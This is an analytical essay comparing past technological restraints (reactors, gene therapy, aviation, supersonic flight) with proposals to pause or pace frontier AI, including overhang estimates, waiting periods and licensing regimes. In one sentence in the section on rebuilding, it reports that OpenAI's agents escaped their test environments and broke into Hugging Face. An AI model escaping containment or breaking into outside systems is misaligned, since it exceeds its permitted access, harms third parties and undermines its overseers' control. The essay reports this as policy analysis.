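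Gene therapy came back slowly. Researchers worldwide kept starting roughly a hundred trials a year through the 2000s, so the halts never stopped the whole field, but investors lost interest and large companies withdrew. In December 2017, 18 years after Gelsinger died, the FDA approved its first gene therapy for an inherited disease, an AAV treatment for a form of blindness.

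## What the returns have in common and whether restraint caused the gains

Gene therapy returned slowly and recombinant DNA research quickly. The table lists both with the other technologies. Where it gives "use" as what stopped, research could continue.

| Technology | What stopped | What kept improving | Who controlled the return | Speed of return | Harm per use | Evidence on harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
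| New American reactors | Orders for new plants | Reactor design, computing | Regulator, utilities, lenders | Slow | Probably fell | Mostly calculations |
| Japan's reactors | Use | Safety equipment abroad | Regulator, governors, courts | Slow, about 1.3 a year | Very likely fell | Fair, but a short operating record |
| Supersonic aircraft | Civil use over land | Military engines, weather models | FAA, manufacturers | No airliner yet | Noise could fall | A few research flights |
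| Gene-edited crops in Europe | Use | Editing tools | Lawmakers, seed companies | Steady in England; EU rules ease in 2028 | No proven harm to reduce | Thin, since few countries monitor |
| Recombinant DNA | Some research | Little, in seven months | Scientists, then the NIH | Fast | Near zero throughout | Strong, from millions of experiments |
| Gene therapy | Some trials | Viral vectors | Regulators, investors | Slow | Fell for some diseases | Good, from years of follow-up |
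| Land speed records | Record attempts | Jet engines | A few drivers | Very fast | Unknown | None |
| Alcohol in the United States | Legal production and sale | Production abroad | Voters | No surge in drinking | Unknown | Poor |
| American warships | Construction above set limits | Aircraft | Congress, rival governments | Very fast once war came | Doesn't apply to weapons | None |

### Why most returns were slow

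In most of these cases, research continued while use stopped, so an overhang should have built up. But only the land speed record clearly jumped as the overhang objection predicts, and the warships are a doubtful second case.

The technologies that returned quickly needed little construction and agreement from few people. Art Arfons needed a $600 engine and his own workshop. A molecular biologist in 1975 already had a laboratory, a grant and the enzymes. A power station needs far more, and even with an early permit TerraPower doesn't expect to start its Kemmerer reactor until 2031.

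Japan doesn't fit this explanation. Its reactors, power lines and customers were already in place, yet the reactors came back at about the rate at which Japan had first built them. The return was slow because regulators, governors and judges dealt with the reactors a few at a time. When the government made an exception for Ohi, the return was quick. The prime minister approved a restart on June 16, 2012, and the first reactor was generating electricity by July 5. Japan did have an overhang, but staged approval kept it from emerging all at once. A government that lifted such a restraint on a single day could not count on the same slow return.

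None of the technologies clearly returned to its old trend, and nobody expects some of them to. American reactors were getting cheaper in the mid-1960s, and AI Impacts notes that if that trend had continued to the present, they would be about a million times cheaper than they are. Advocates of nuclear power hope for only a tenfold reduction from lighter regulation, which would bring costs back to the level of the 1960s. The millionfold figure is unreliable because the trend covers only four years, but it shows the risk of measuring an overhang by extending an old trend.

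### Gains that restraint forced and gains that came anyway

A restraint deserves credit for a safety gain only if nobody would have made the gain at about the same time without it. The weakened bacteria of the 1970s are the strongest example, because hardly anyone would have wanted such fragile organisms without the new safety rules.

Most of the other gains came from different fields or from using the technologies. Quiet supersonic flight drew on computing and weather forecasting, and crop editing drew on medical research. Reactor designers and gene therapists learned most from Three Mile Island and the leukemia cases, which both happened while the technologies were in use.

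Restraint seems to have led people to adopt safer technology more than to invent it. Safer gene therapy vectors and filtered reactor vents both existed long before the halts, but most doctors and Japan's utilities adopted them only afterward.

Even in Japan an accident came first, and accidents create pressure for safety on their own. The nearest thing to a control group is the United States, where reactors kept running after Fukushima and the regulator did not require filters. The filters are therefore a rough measure of what the shutdown added in Japan. They probably overstate its effect, because the accident happened in Japan and the public there would have demanded more than Americans did even if every reactor had kept running.

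Claims that restraint led to better rules need similar care, because some of the improvement is only the end of a bad rule. The EU's new law on edited crops looks better than the 2018 ruling that had restrained them, but Argentina had a workable test for edited crops in 2015 without ever having stopped them.

### The cases that are missing

Every technology in the table has returned or is returning. That makes the sample suitable for studying what happens when a restraint ends, but biased for judging whether restraint makes technologies safer, because governments often lift a restraint after someone has persuaded them that the danger has shrunk. If governments restrained 20 technologies and only the five that became safer returned, a study of the returns would find that all of them had improved, although only a quarter of the restrained technologies had.

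Many restrained technologies never returned. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas lists nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological weapons and military weather control, along with most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs that governments started or considered. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* adds geoengineering, whose value it estimates at trillions of dollars a year by mid-century. Maas thinks people underestimate how common restraint has been, because unbuilt machines end up in footnotes and later observers assume they would never have worked. Some of those machines would not have worked, so we can't infer from this list how often restraint alone kept a useful technology away.

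The table may also leave out sudden returns, such as that of accurate civilian GPS. Until May 2000, the American government deliberately degraded the GPS signal that civilians received. When it stopped, existing civilian receivers became up to ten times more accurate overnight. The capability was already finished and needed only permission, but hardly anyone thinks of GPS as a technology that came back, because people had been using the weaker version all along.

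### Commercial aviation kept flying

The other missing group is technologies that became safer without a long halt, and commercial aviation has the best records. According to MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*, Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated that a passenger's risk of death per boarding fell from 1 in 350,000 in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22. That is a 39-fold improvement, or roughly a halving of the risk every decade.

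Total harm fell too, even though people flew more. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) compares the decade to 2015 with the decade to 2025. Departures rose by 22% and the rate of fatal accidents fell by 60%, so the number of fatal accidents dropped by about half.

The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), counted 394 deaths on board in 2025, about twice the five-year average. Most were from the crash of Air India flight 171, which Boeing leaves out because investigators have yet to classify its cause. Even with 2025 included, IATA's fatal accident rate fell from one per 3.5 million flights in 2012–16 to one per 5.6 million in 2021–25.

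Manufacturers improved their aircraft while airlines kept flying older ones. Since 1988 a growing share of jets have had computers that stop pilots from stalling the aircraft or banking too steeply. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) reports 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights over ten years for these jets, the newest generation, compared with about 0.12 to 0.14 for the previous generation. Airbus' *Accident Rates* reports a 91% reduction in accidents in which pilots lose control in flight, and partly credits the computers.

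Airbus sells these aircraft, and its figures leave out the Air India crash, which involved a newest-generation jet. Adding that crash would raise the 0.04 by less than 0.01. A more serious problem is that newer jets may fly more often for well-run airlines at well-equipped airports. This could matter a great deal, because Barnett and Reig Torra found that passengers in the least safe group of countries were 36.5 times as likely to die per boarding as those in the safest group. The computers probably account for much of the reduction in losses of control, but less of the overall difference between generations.

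More flying makes people safer only if somebody studies the accidents. IATA found that governments had completed only 63% of the accident reports they owed for 2019 to 2023. In Africa, which has the highest accident rate, they had completed 19%. Poverty could explain both the missing reports and the high accident rate, so the figures don't prove that missing reports cause crashes.

Aviation's halts have been limited to particular models. After two Comet airliners broke up in 1954, Britain grounded the type, and engineers put a fuselage in a water tank and pressurized it repeatedly until the metal cracked. They found this serious weakness while no passengers were flying in the Comet. In 2019, regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes that killed 346 people. The United States kept it grounded for 20 months while Boeing changed the software. Airlines kept flying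 other aircraft during both groundings. Aviation's record is good evidence that large safety gains don't require a general halt, but it doesn't show that stopping a faulty model is useless.

Learning through use also meant that people died. Boeing counts 30,434 deaths on board commercial jets since 1959. The public accepted these deaths partly because no single crash threatened everyone else, and investigators could learn from each crash before the next. Gene therapy is similar, since doctors learned from one patient at a time. Reactors are much less so, because serious accidents are too rare for engineers to learn from them often, and a single one can force whole towns to evacuate.

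### What people forget during a halt

Aviation also never lost its experienced staff. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that a long enough halt could partly uninvent even the atomic bomb. They distinguished explicit knowledge, which people can preserve in documents, from tacit knowledge, which they acquire only by practice, as a child learns to ride a bicycle. If the people with tacit knowledge die without training successors, whoever wants it back must go through something like the original process of discovery.

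Their first piece of evidence is that physicists badly underestimated the work. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer thought that about six theorists could solve the theoretical problems of the bomb. Less than three years later, Los Alamos had a technical staff of around 3,000, according to MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, which reprints the study. The staff had to learn to cast explosives without bubbles, shape plutonium, and fire dozens of detonators at almost the same instant.

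Copying the bomb was hard too. In 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch of it with measurements and a detailed description. Soviet physicists still needed four years to build one, slightly longer than the Americans had taken, according to *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper article by the two sociologists. But much of that time went to producing plutonium in a country ruined by war, so the delay is weaker evidence of the difficulty of copying than it looks.

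A later case supports them better. American factories stopped making Fogbank, a secret material for warheads, in 1989. When the government wanted more of it in the 2000s, most of the people who had made it were gone and the records were poor. Engineers built a new plant and followed the old process as well as they could, but the product didn't work properly. They eventually found that modern purification was removing an impurity the material needed, which the original workers had never known mattered.

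The loss of tacit knowledge mostly weakens the overhang objection. MacKenzie and Spinardi compare tacit knowledge to friction, because the need for it slows a return even when every drawing survives. The inexperienced workers at Vogtle are an example. But how much a return slows depends on how long people stop. MacKenzie and Spinardi suggest that bomb-making skill might take two generations to vanish. The biologists who paused their work in 1974, by contrast, forgot nothing in seven months. MacKenzie and Spinardi also concede that builders can borrow skills from related industries, that knowing a task is possible makes it easier, and that a cruder design might need less skill. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats lost skill as only one part of dismantling a technology, along with changes to its materials and institutions.

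The effect on safety is worse, because judging whether a machine is safe is also a skill. In 1958 the United States stopped nuclear tests for three years, which left weapons designers no way to check whether their computer models were right. Designers told MacKenzie and Spinardi that people came to trust the models more during that time, especially after some senior staff had left. One recalled that young people "really believe them if the old timers have left". When testing resumed, a test showed that the models had badly underestimated how the decay of tritium, a radioactive gas that boosts the explosion, affected aging weapons.

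A restraint on use could make this problem worse than a restraint on research. If research continues, designers stay in practice and keep producing more powerful machines, while the people who would operate and inspect them gain no experience with them. If research also stopped, both groups would lose skill together. None of the cases tests this directly, but Japan's reactors support the part about operators, since TEPCO's staff were out of practice when they restarted Kashiwazaki-Kariwa.

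Simulators can help. To carry passengers, American airline pilots must have made three takeoffs and landings in the past 90 days, and those made in an approved simulator count. This works because aircraft fly every day, so engineers can keep correcting the simulator with data from real flights. During a long halt, engineers have no new real-world data to correct a simulator with, which is how the weapons designers came to trust a model that was wrong.

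## What a pause in AI development would store up

The jump in AI development after a pause would depend on what kept growing during it. Chips could build up, along with training methods not yet in use, trained models that developers aren't allowed to use, and the money and staff to start again. All of these could also decline during the pause.

### What drives AI progress now

Researchers use a measure called effective compute, which multiplies the amount of computation a developer runs by how efficiently its methods use it. A method that halves the computation needed for a given result doubles effective compute, just as doubling the number of chips would.

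Methods have recently improved faster than chips. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. They placed 179 models and 38 tests on one scale, assuming that a model's score on a test depends on the gap between its capability and the test's difficulty. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an older estimate of a threefold annual fall, and reports that a dollar buys only about 1.3 times as much computation each year.

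Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, also writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that were among the best in the world, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and outsiders had usually overestimated the amount. He still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need it for the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

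OpenAI's figures suggest that progress has sped up. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, illustrates how these predictions are scored with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The score is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to "chocolate" after seeing the first three words. The pretraining loss is the average of such scores over many tokens, and lower is better. At a loss of 0.7, the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 50%.

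OpenAI published the losses of 13 models on its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to them in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast, although standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. The second line covers less than a year. OpenAI also did not publish how much compute each model used, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the drop came from better methods and how much from bigger runs. The difference matters for a pause because better methods could accumulate unused while it lasted.

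AI itself probably explains part of the acceleration. METR also studied Anthropic from the inside. It found that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times as fast), and that AI doing research probably caused most of the increase, according to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). The evidence is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

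### Chips

Lower prices alone would let a dollar buy about 1.7 times as much computation after two years, but budgets have grown much faster. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023, and by the third quarter of 2026 it was spending at a rate of almost $40 billion a year.

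A rule that stopped only the largest training runs would leave few of these chips idle. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, does roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in training and rents for about $2 an hour. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost about $140 million, or about 0.3% of Anthropic's yearly spending on compute. A reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that the largest Claude models may have used more, since Kaplan's figure covers only most Claude models. Even a run ten times as large would cost less than 4% of that spending. Most of the rest goes to experiments and to running finished models. A developer could therefore afford a much bigger run today, and a pause would widen the existing gap between the runs developers do and the runs they could afford.

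Chips wear out and go out of date, and companies order fewer when they can't put them to their most valuable use. Chips that serve customers during a pause also bring in revenue, which a company would lose by switching them to training. A company that accepted that loss could switch them within days, and a large training run would then take weeks or months.

AI companies could suddenly use much more compute after a pause only if they had kept buying chips and building data centers during it, for instance to serve more customers, because new capacity takes time to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year between the start of a project and the finished product.

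### Training methods

Better methods include better data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), Patel and Han trained small models using combinations of public designs and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, training became 44 times as efficient in six years, or about 1.9 times as efficient each year, far less than sixfold.

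Their experiments used at most 10¹⁹ operations, ten million times fewer than 10²⁶, which may explain part of the difference. Many methods help more in larger runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented figures for "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the model for each token. In the example, it makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. A method that looks minor during a pause could therefore help much more when large runs resume. But researchers who can only run small experiments may discard methods that would have helped at full size.

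It is unclear whether a limit on training would push more effort into finding better training methods. AI Impacts doubts it, arguing that the staff who scale up training runs can't easily switch to inventing algorithms, that laboratories don't lack money for that work, and that they would already have made more progress on algorithms if they could. Anthropic is more worried. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), the company points out that laboratories under a limit on pretraining could spend the time finding better ways to train. AI Impacts' argument about staff is weaker now that AI does a growing share of the research, because developers can reassign AI agents more easily than they can reassign people.

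But those agents need chips for their experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that methods improve only as long as researchers get more compute to test them. In its model, halving the growth of compute also halves the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. The paper acknowledges that this assumption is contestable. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, notes that Anthropic seems to have doubled its pace through extra AI labor without running short of compute, though he thinks a shortage could still come later.

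Methods stored up during a pause cost almost nothing to keep. If they leak, more people can use them and the original developer still has them. A developer could build most of them into its first training run after the pause, so they would start to matter within months of the pause ending.

### Models that nobody may use

A model that has been trained but not released needs only permission and enough chips to run it, so developers could release it within days. A pause in training wouldn't add to the stock of such models, but developers would begin the pause with whatever they already had. Anthropic's charts include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scores well above Fable 5.2, the company's best public model, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 机器之心. If training stopped tomorrow,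 the public might keep seeing better models for months.

A pause would build up a stock of unused models only if developers were allowed to train models but not use them. Unlike a stockpile of chips, this stock wouldn't simply grow with each addition, because each new model makes the older ones less valuable. The important measure is therefore the gap between the best unused model and the best one in use.

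### Money and staff

Developers can keep selling access to existing models during most kinds of pause, so they might accumulate cash. Latent Space's *Anthropic files for $2T IPO in 2 weeks* reports that Anthropic had $134 billion in cash when it filed to sell shares. That would pay for more than three years of compute at its current rate of spending, even without revenue.

Investors' willingness to put in more money is less durable. They have funded rapid growth because they expect each model to earn more than the last. During a pause, slower developers could catch up with the frontier and charge less, which would reduce profits. A pause would therefore weaken the feedback loop described earlier, in which each model helps pay for the next.

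Few people know how to build frontier models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands have the skills to contribute to the research it would restrict. Most of them would keep those skills through a two-year pause, but some would take other jobs. A company with cash can rebuild its team quickly if its former staff are still available, but much more slowly if it has to train new people.

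### What two years would store

A rough calculation shows which stored-up gains would matter most. Suppose that methods improve sixfold a year, that the computation a dollar buys grows 1.3-fold a year, and that budgets would triple every year without a pause, as OpenAI's have. Suppose also that a given increase in effective compute is equally useful whether it comes from chips or methods. Normal progress then multiplies effective compute by 6 × 1.3 × 3, or about 23, each year.

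The table shows what a two-year pause would store up. "Flat" budgets stay at today's level. The last column converts the total into months of normal progress.

| What stops | Budgets | Gain from chips | Gain from methods | Total gain | Months of normal progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Keep tripling | 15 | 36 | about 550 | 24 |
| Large training runs | Flat | 1.7 | 36 | about 60 | 16 |
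| Training runs and research | Keep tripling | 15 | none | 15 | 10 |
| Training runs and research | Flat | 1.7 | none | 1.7 | 2 |

If a pause stops only large training runs, developers can later recover almost everything they lose. Stopping research as well cuts the overhang by more than half, and by much more if investors also hold back funding.

The results depend on which estimate of algorithmic progress is right. With the older threefold figure, the second and third rows both come to about 13 months. The first two rows are probably too high, because they assume that research would go just as fast without large runs to test its results. If it went half as fast, the second row would fall from 16 months to about nine. If methods improve only as fast as compute for experiments grows, flat budgets would slow research enough to lower that row to less than five months.

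Kaplan's account suggests that the table instead understates how much methods contribute to normal progress, because the compute in frontier training runs may be growing much more slowly than company budgets. If training budgets did not grow, methods would account for 21 of the 24 months. A ban on research would then remove almost the whole overhang, while a ban on large runs alone would remove almost none of it.

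### Each restraint stores something different

The AI Futures Project has compared several ways of pacing AI, meaning slowing it without halting it. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, observe that almost all of them create an overhang, but the kind varies. Algorithms accumulate under a limit on pretraining, compute accumulates under a cap on compute for research, and capability accumulates under a delay before developers may use new models.

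OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed the limit on pretraining. Developers would agree not to go below a certain pretraining loss until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. He expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7, according to a post that quotes him at length, Davidmanheim (2026), *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*.

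Such a limit on pretraining would leave developers free to improve their models in later stages of training. Lorica cites OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index that combines many tests. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied 19 models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same pretraining loss, newer ones still improved about half as fast as the best open models overall. He concludes that a limit could at most halve the speed of progress, though he isn't sure this applies to the leading closed models. The finding also means that a limit on pretraining would store up fewer unused improvements than a full halt, because developers would use some of them as they went.

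Under the cap proposed in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a company could spend only 15% of its compute on making models more capable. The rest would go to customers, safety research and other uses. In the paper's illustration, a company now spends 64% on capabilities, so ending the cap would let it more than quadruple that compute at once. If the percentages stayed the same, the jump would be the same multiple however long the cap lasted, and there would be no stored-up results from experiments the company hadn't run. The compute spent on capabilities would still grow under the cap as the company's total grew. If that total grew 3.9-fold a year (budgets tripling, and prices improving as above), compute for capabilities would exceed today's level after about 13 months. That is close to Larsen and Dean's rough estimate that the cap would delay an intelligence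 explosion by a year.

Under a waiting period, developers may train a new model but can't use it to help build the next one until some time has passed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a legal requirement of 60 to 90 days and has committed his company to try 14 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, modeled both periods and a six-week delay to a pretraining run. The table gives his median results alongside Larsen and Dean's estimate for the cap.

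| Restraint | What it stores | Delay to dangerous AI |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run delayed by six weeks, research continues | Algorithms | 2 to 3 days |
| Waiting period of 14 days | Capability | 2 weeks until AI fully automates AI research, 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Capability | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months for the same milestones |
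| 15% cap on compute for capabilities, from January 2027 | Compute | About a year until an intelligence explosion |

The first row illustrates the overhang objection on a small scale. Developers lose 42 days of pretraining, but because their research continues, they end up only two or three days behind. Lifland thinks his model slightly underestimates the delay, but even if it were a week, they would still have recovered more than 80% of the lost time.

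The waiting periods work better because AI now contributes to its own development. Delaying the use of one model also delays its successor, and the delays add up. The overhang also stays small, because abolishing a 90-day waiting period would let developers start using models at most 90 days newer than before, whether the rule had lasted one year or ten. Under a limit on pretraining, by contrast, unused algorithms accumulate for as long as the limit lasts.

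These delay estimates are uncertain because they come from models by people who want AI to slow down, and because Lifland generously assumes that the longer waiting period would start in January 2027 and apply to every small improvement. The comparison between restraints is more reliable than the exact figures because it follows from what each restraint still lets developers do.

Larsen and colleagues argue that a restraint that creates an overhang does net harm only if the damage from faster progress later outweighs the benefit of the extra time before it. This is the same comparison as in the earlier example of catch-up growth. They support a limit on pretraining despite its overhang, and would support it much more strongly if it also restricted the buildup of unused algorithms.

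### Releasing the stores slowly or keeping them small

A government can release an overhang gradually. AI Impacts suggests a ceiling on training that rises over time. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* recommends caps that rise at an adjustable rate, or taxes that governments can raise and lower. It also warns against pausing too early. Nobody knows exactly when the most dangerous period will come, and a pause that ends before it may give people no extra time during that period, or even leave them with less.

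Gradual release is slow because progress keeps accumulating while a government releases what was stored. Suppose a two-year pause has stored two years of progress, and the government then lets capabilities rise at the old rate. The gap between possible and permitted capabilities never closes, so the restraint has to stay in place indefinitely. If permitted capabilities rise 1.5 times as fast, the gap takes four years to close. A government that wants to end the restraint must therefore accept some catch-up growth or find a way to reduce the stored progress.

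MIRI, a research group that has long warned about superintelligence, wants to reduce what a pause would store up. Its proposed agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and restrict research into better methods. Without the research restriction, the limit on training runs would soon stop working. If methods improved threefold a year, then in a little over four years a run at the limit would match a current run of 10²⁶ operations. At sixfold a year, this would take about two and a half years. Progress can also come in jumps. MIRI cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own.

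The agreement would let existing chips keep running existing models, which would leave a large compute overhang. MIRI admits that this would allow a country to break out of the agreement quickly. If governments dismantled the chips and the industry that makes them, rebuilding might take a decade or more, but people would lose the benefits of the AI they already have.

MIRI concedes that restricting research is normally a bad idea. Restrictions could also hold back safety work, since researchers often learn how to control models by studying new ones. MIRI tries to limit this harm by keeping the ban narrow and allowing specialized systems such as self-driving cars. It suggests that governments might lift the restrictions once safety researchers have a record of success over several years and governments have set up a single, internationally monitored project to continue development. Such a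 project could choose how quickly to use the stored chips and methods, which would be hard for competing companies.

### If the money never came back

Some critics of a pause fear that AI would stagnate for decades rather than jump ahead, even after governments allowed development to resume, because investors would move their money elsewhere, chip-makers would cut production, and researchers would change careers. Gene therapy offers some support for this, since its investors lost interest after Jesse Gelsinger's death in 1999. According to Epoch AI, AI investors facing uncertain returns are likely to spend in steps, waiting to see what each generation of products earns before paying for the next. A pause would interrupt those steps and leave investors with no recent results to judge by.

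In her 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, disputed the charge that any slowdown is hostile to technology. She argued that some technologies are better than others, and that someone who expects advanced AI to destroy the world is no more a Luddite for leaving it out of the future than for refusing radioactive toothpaste. This answers the fear of general stagnation well, because medicine, energy and specialized AI could all advance while the most dangerous systems were paused. It doesn't show that money would return to frontier AI after a pause. If advanced AI turned out to be safe and very useful, a delay of decades would be a serious loss.

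A short pause seems unlikely to cause long stagnation, because leading AI developers already have products that people pay for, whereas gene therapy companies in 1999 had almost none. But a ban lasting ten or twenty years could lead staff to leave the field and investors to stop funding it, as the long gap in reactor orders did in the United States.

The stagnation objection and the overhang objection conflict, because a jump needs chips, methods, money and skilled people to be ready when the pause ends, whereas stagnation happens when they aren't. In the calculation above, flat budgets alone cut the overhang of a two-year pause on large runs from 24 months to 16, or to less than five if research depends heavily on growing compute. The more a pause frightens investors, the smaller the jump afterwards. A critic unsure which will happen can give each some probability, but can't count the full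 harm of both against a pause.

A pause could lead to both stagnation and a sudden jump in AI capabilities. Investors might abandon the largest projects while a smaller number of researchers, helped by AI agents, kept improving methods. AI would then stagnate during the pause and jump when someone applied the new methods to the remaining chips. Stagnation and the jump could also happen in different countries, if companies under the pause lost their funding and rivals elsewhere used the methods those companies had published. Restricting research would make the jump smaller in either case, but it would also drive away more of the people needed to restart development, making stagnation more likely.

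## Which features of these returns would hold for AI

Most of the technologies that returned slowly needed new construction, official permission, or both. AI would need very little construction, so permission would matter much more, as would anything a regulator could measure before granting it.

### Little to rebuild

Anyone who has a finished model can copy it in minutes, and the data centers to run it already exist. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, quotes a company filing in which Anthropic describes its computing power as "a single, fungible pool" that it moves among research, model development, customers and internal use. Anthropic also warns in the filing that some leased or dedicated infrastructure might suit new needs poorly, which could make switching uses harder.

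Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January, to secure its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and improve the model's alignment, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. This is a small version of a pause, and the company can end it by deciding to, without rehiring a workforce or reopening a factory.

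Slow physical rollout, then, mostly would not hold for AI. AI is closer to Japan's idle reactors, which were already built, than to the new ones at Vogtle. Customers would still take time to adopt new models, but that gives less protection than it does with aircraft, which can't disturb anyone until they fly, because a model can do harm before it has any customers. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

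### Who would approve a restart

Staged approval slowed Japan's return, and the United States has no agency that could do the same for AI. Amodei wants one, and in November his *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out five principles for federal legislation. Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026) describes them in detail. The table compares the principles with state law, and its entries for California's and New York's requirements on testing and safety frameworks follow the summary in Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

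| Subject | Amodei's principles | State laws |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Each time a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally | California and New York require a published framework for evaluating catastrophic risks |
| Testing | Mandatory, by government agencies or organizations they license | Developers publish summaries of their own tests |
| Outside access | Evaluators inside the company, with roughly an employee's access | Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028 |
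| Serious incidents | Companies must disclose them | Companies must report them within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York |
| Power to stop a model | Government can block releases as well as internal training and use | No approval needed before training or release |
| Speed | A waiting period before a new model helps build the next, and limits on the industry's pace | No limit |

New York's law takes effect in January 2027. Like California's, it mainly requires disclosure, which would not stagger developers' return after a pause. If a pause ended tomorrow, California would learn how developers evaluate risk but could not make them resume one at a time.

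A power to block is also weaker than a license. A developer who needs a license must wait for approval, while one facing only a power to block can go ahead unless the regulator objects, so a slow or understaffed regulator delays the return only under a license. Japan's reactors came back a few at a time because they needed approval before restarting. A law based on Amodei's principles would have a similar effect only if developers had to wait for their models' test results before going ahead.

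An approval process for AI could be built, but most of the work remains. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examined a proposal from OpenAI and found that it covered overriding state laws in far more detail than the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors on which everything else depended. Politics could also obstruct this work. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto any regulation. If a scare led to an emergency pause before an approval agency existed, nobody would be able to end the pause in stages.

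The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes here in a personal capacity, calls this part of a restraint "green-lighting". *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith 2026) argues that a plan that only stops development leaves out some of the hardest problems. Carlsmith doubts that the best model is a single pause after which the race suddenly resumes. He would rather each new level of capability require its own approval, under standards that regulators can adjust as they learn. This would also answer much of the overhang objection, because the restraint would not be lifted all at once.

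He thinks this is feasible within one country, where a company would submit a safety case (a structured argument that its next step is safe) to a neutral body, much as aircraft makers do with the FAA. It is much harder between rival countries. Reviewers would need to see the most sensitive details of an American model, and if some reviewers might work for China, the United States would assume its secrets had leaked. Those secrets would then speed up any hidden project the agreement was supposed to prevent.

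### What a standard could measure

The proposed rule on supersonic flight works because the FAA can measure a boom. For AI, the measure that companies have discussed most is pretraining loss, which OpenAI suggested as the basis for shared limits. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarizes them: loss misses gains from reinforcement learning, developers can shift it by changing the training mix or the test format, and a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous.

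Ranking models by loss can put them in the wrong order. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 should be stronger than its o3 judging by its lower loss, but it scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index and o3 scored 149. Each company also measures loss on its own code, so outsiders can compare how fast two companies' losses fall but not the losses themselves.

Even a perfect version of this measure would have the same fault as the 1973 supersonic ban, which limited an aircraft's speed rather than the harm it caused. Loss tracks what a model can do, so a limit on loss would hold back a very capable model that behaved well and allow a slightly weaker one that didn't. The limit may still be worth having while nobody can measure the harm, which was the FAA's position in 1973, but the FAA's stopgap lasted 53 years.

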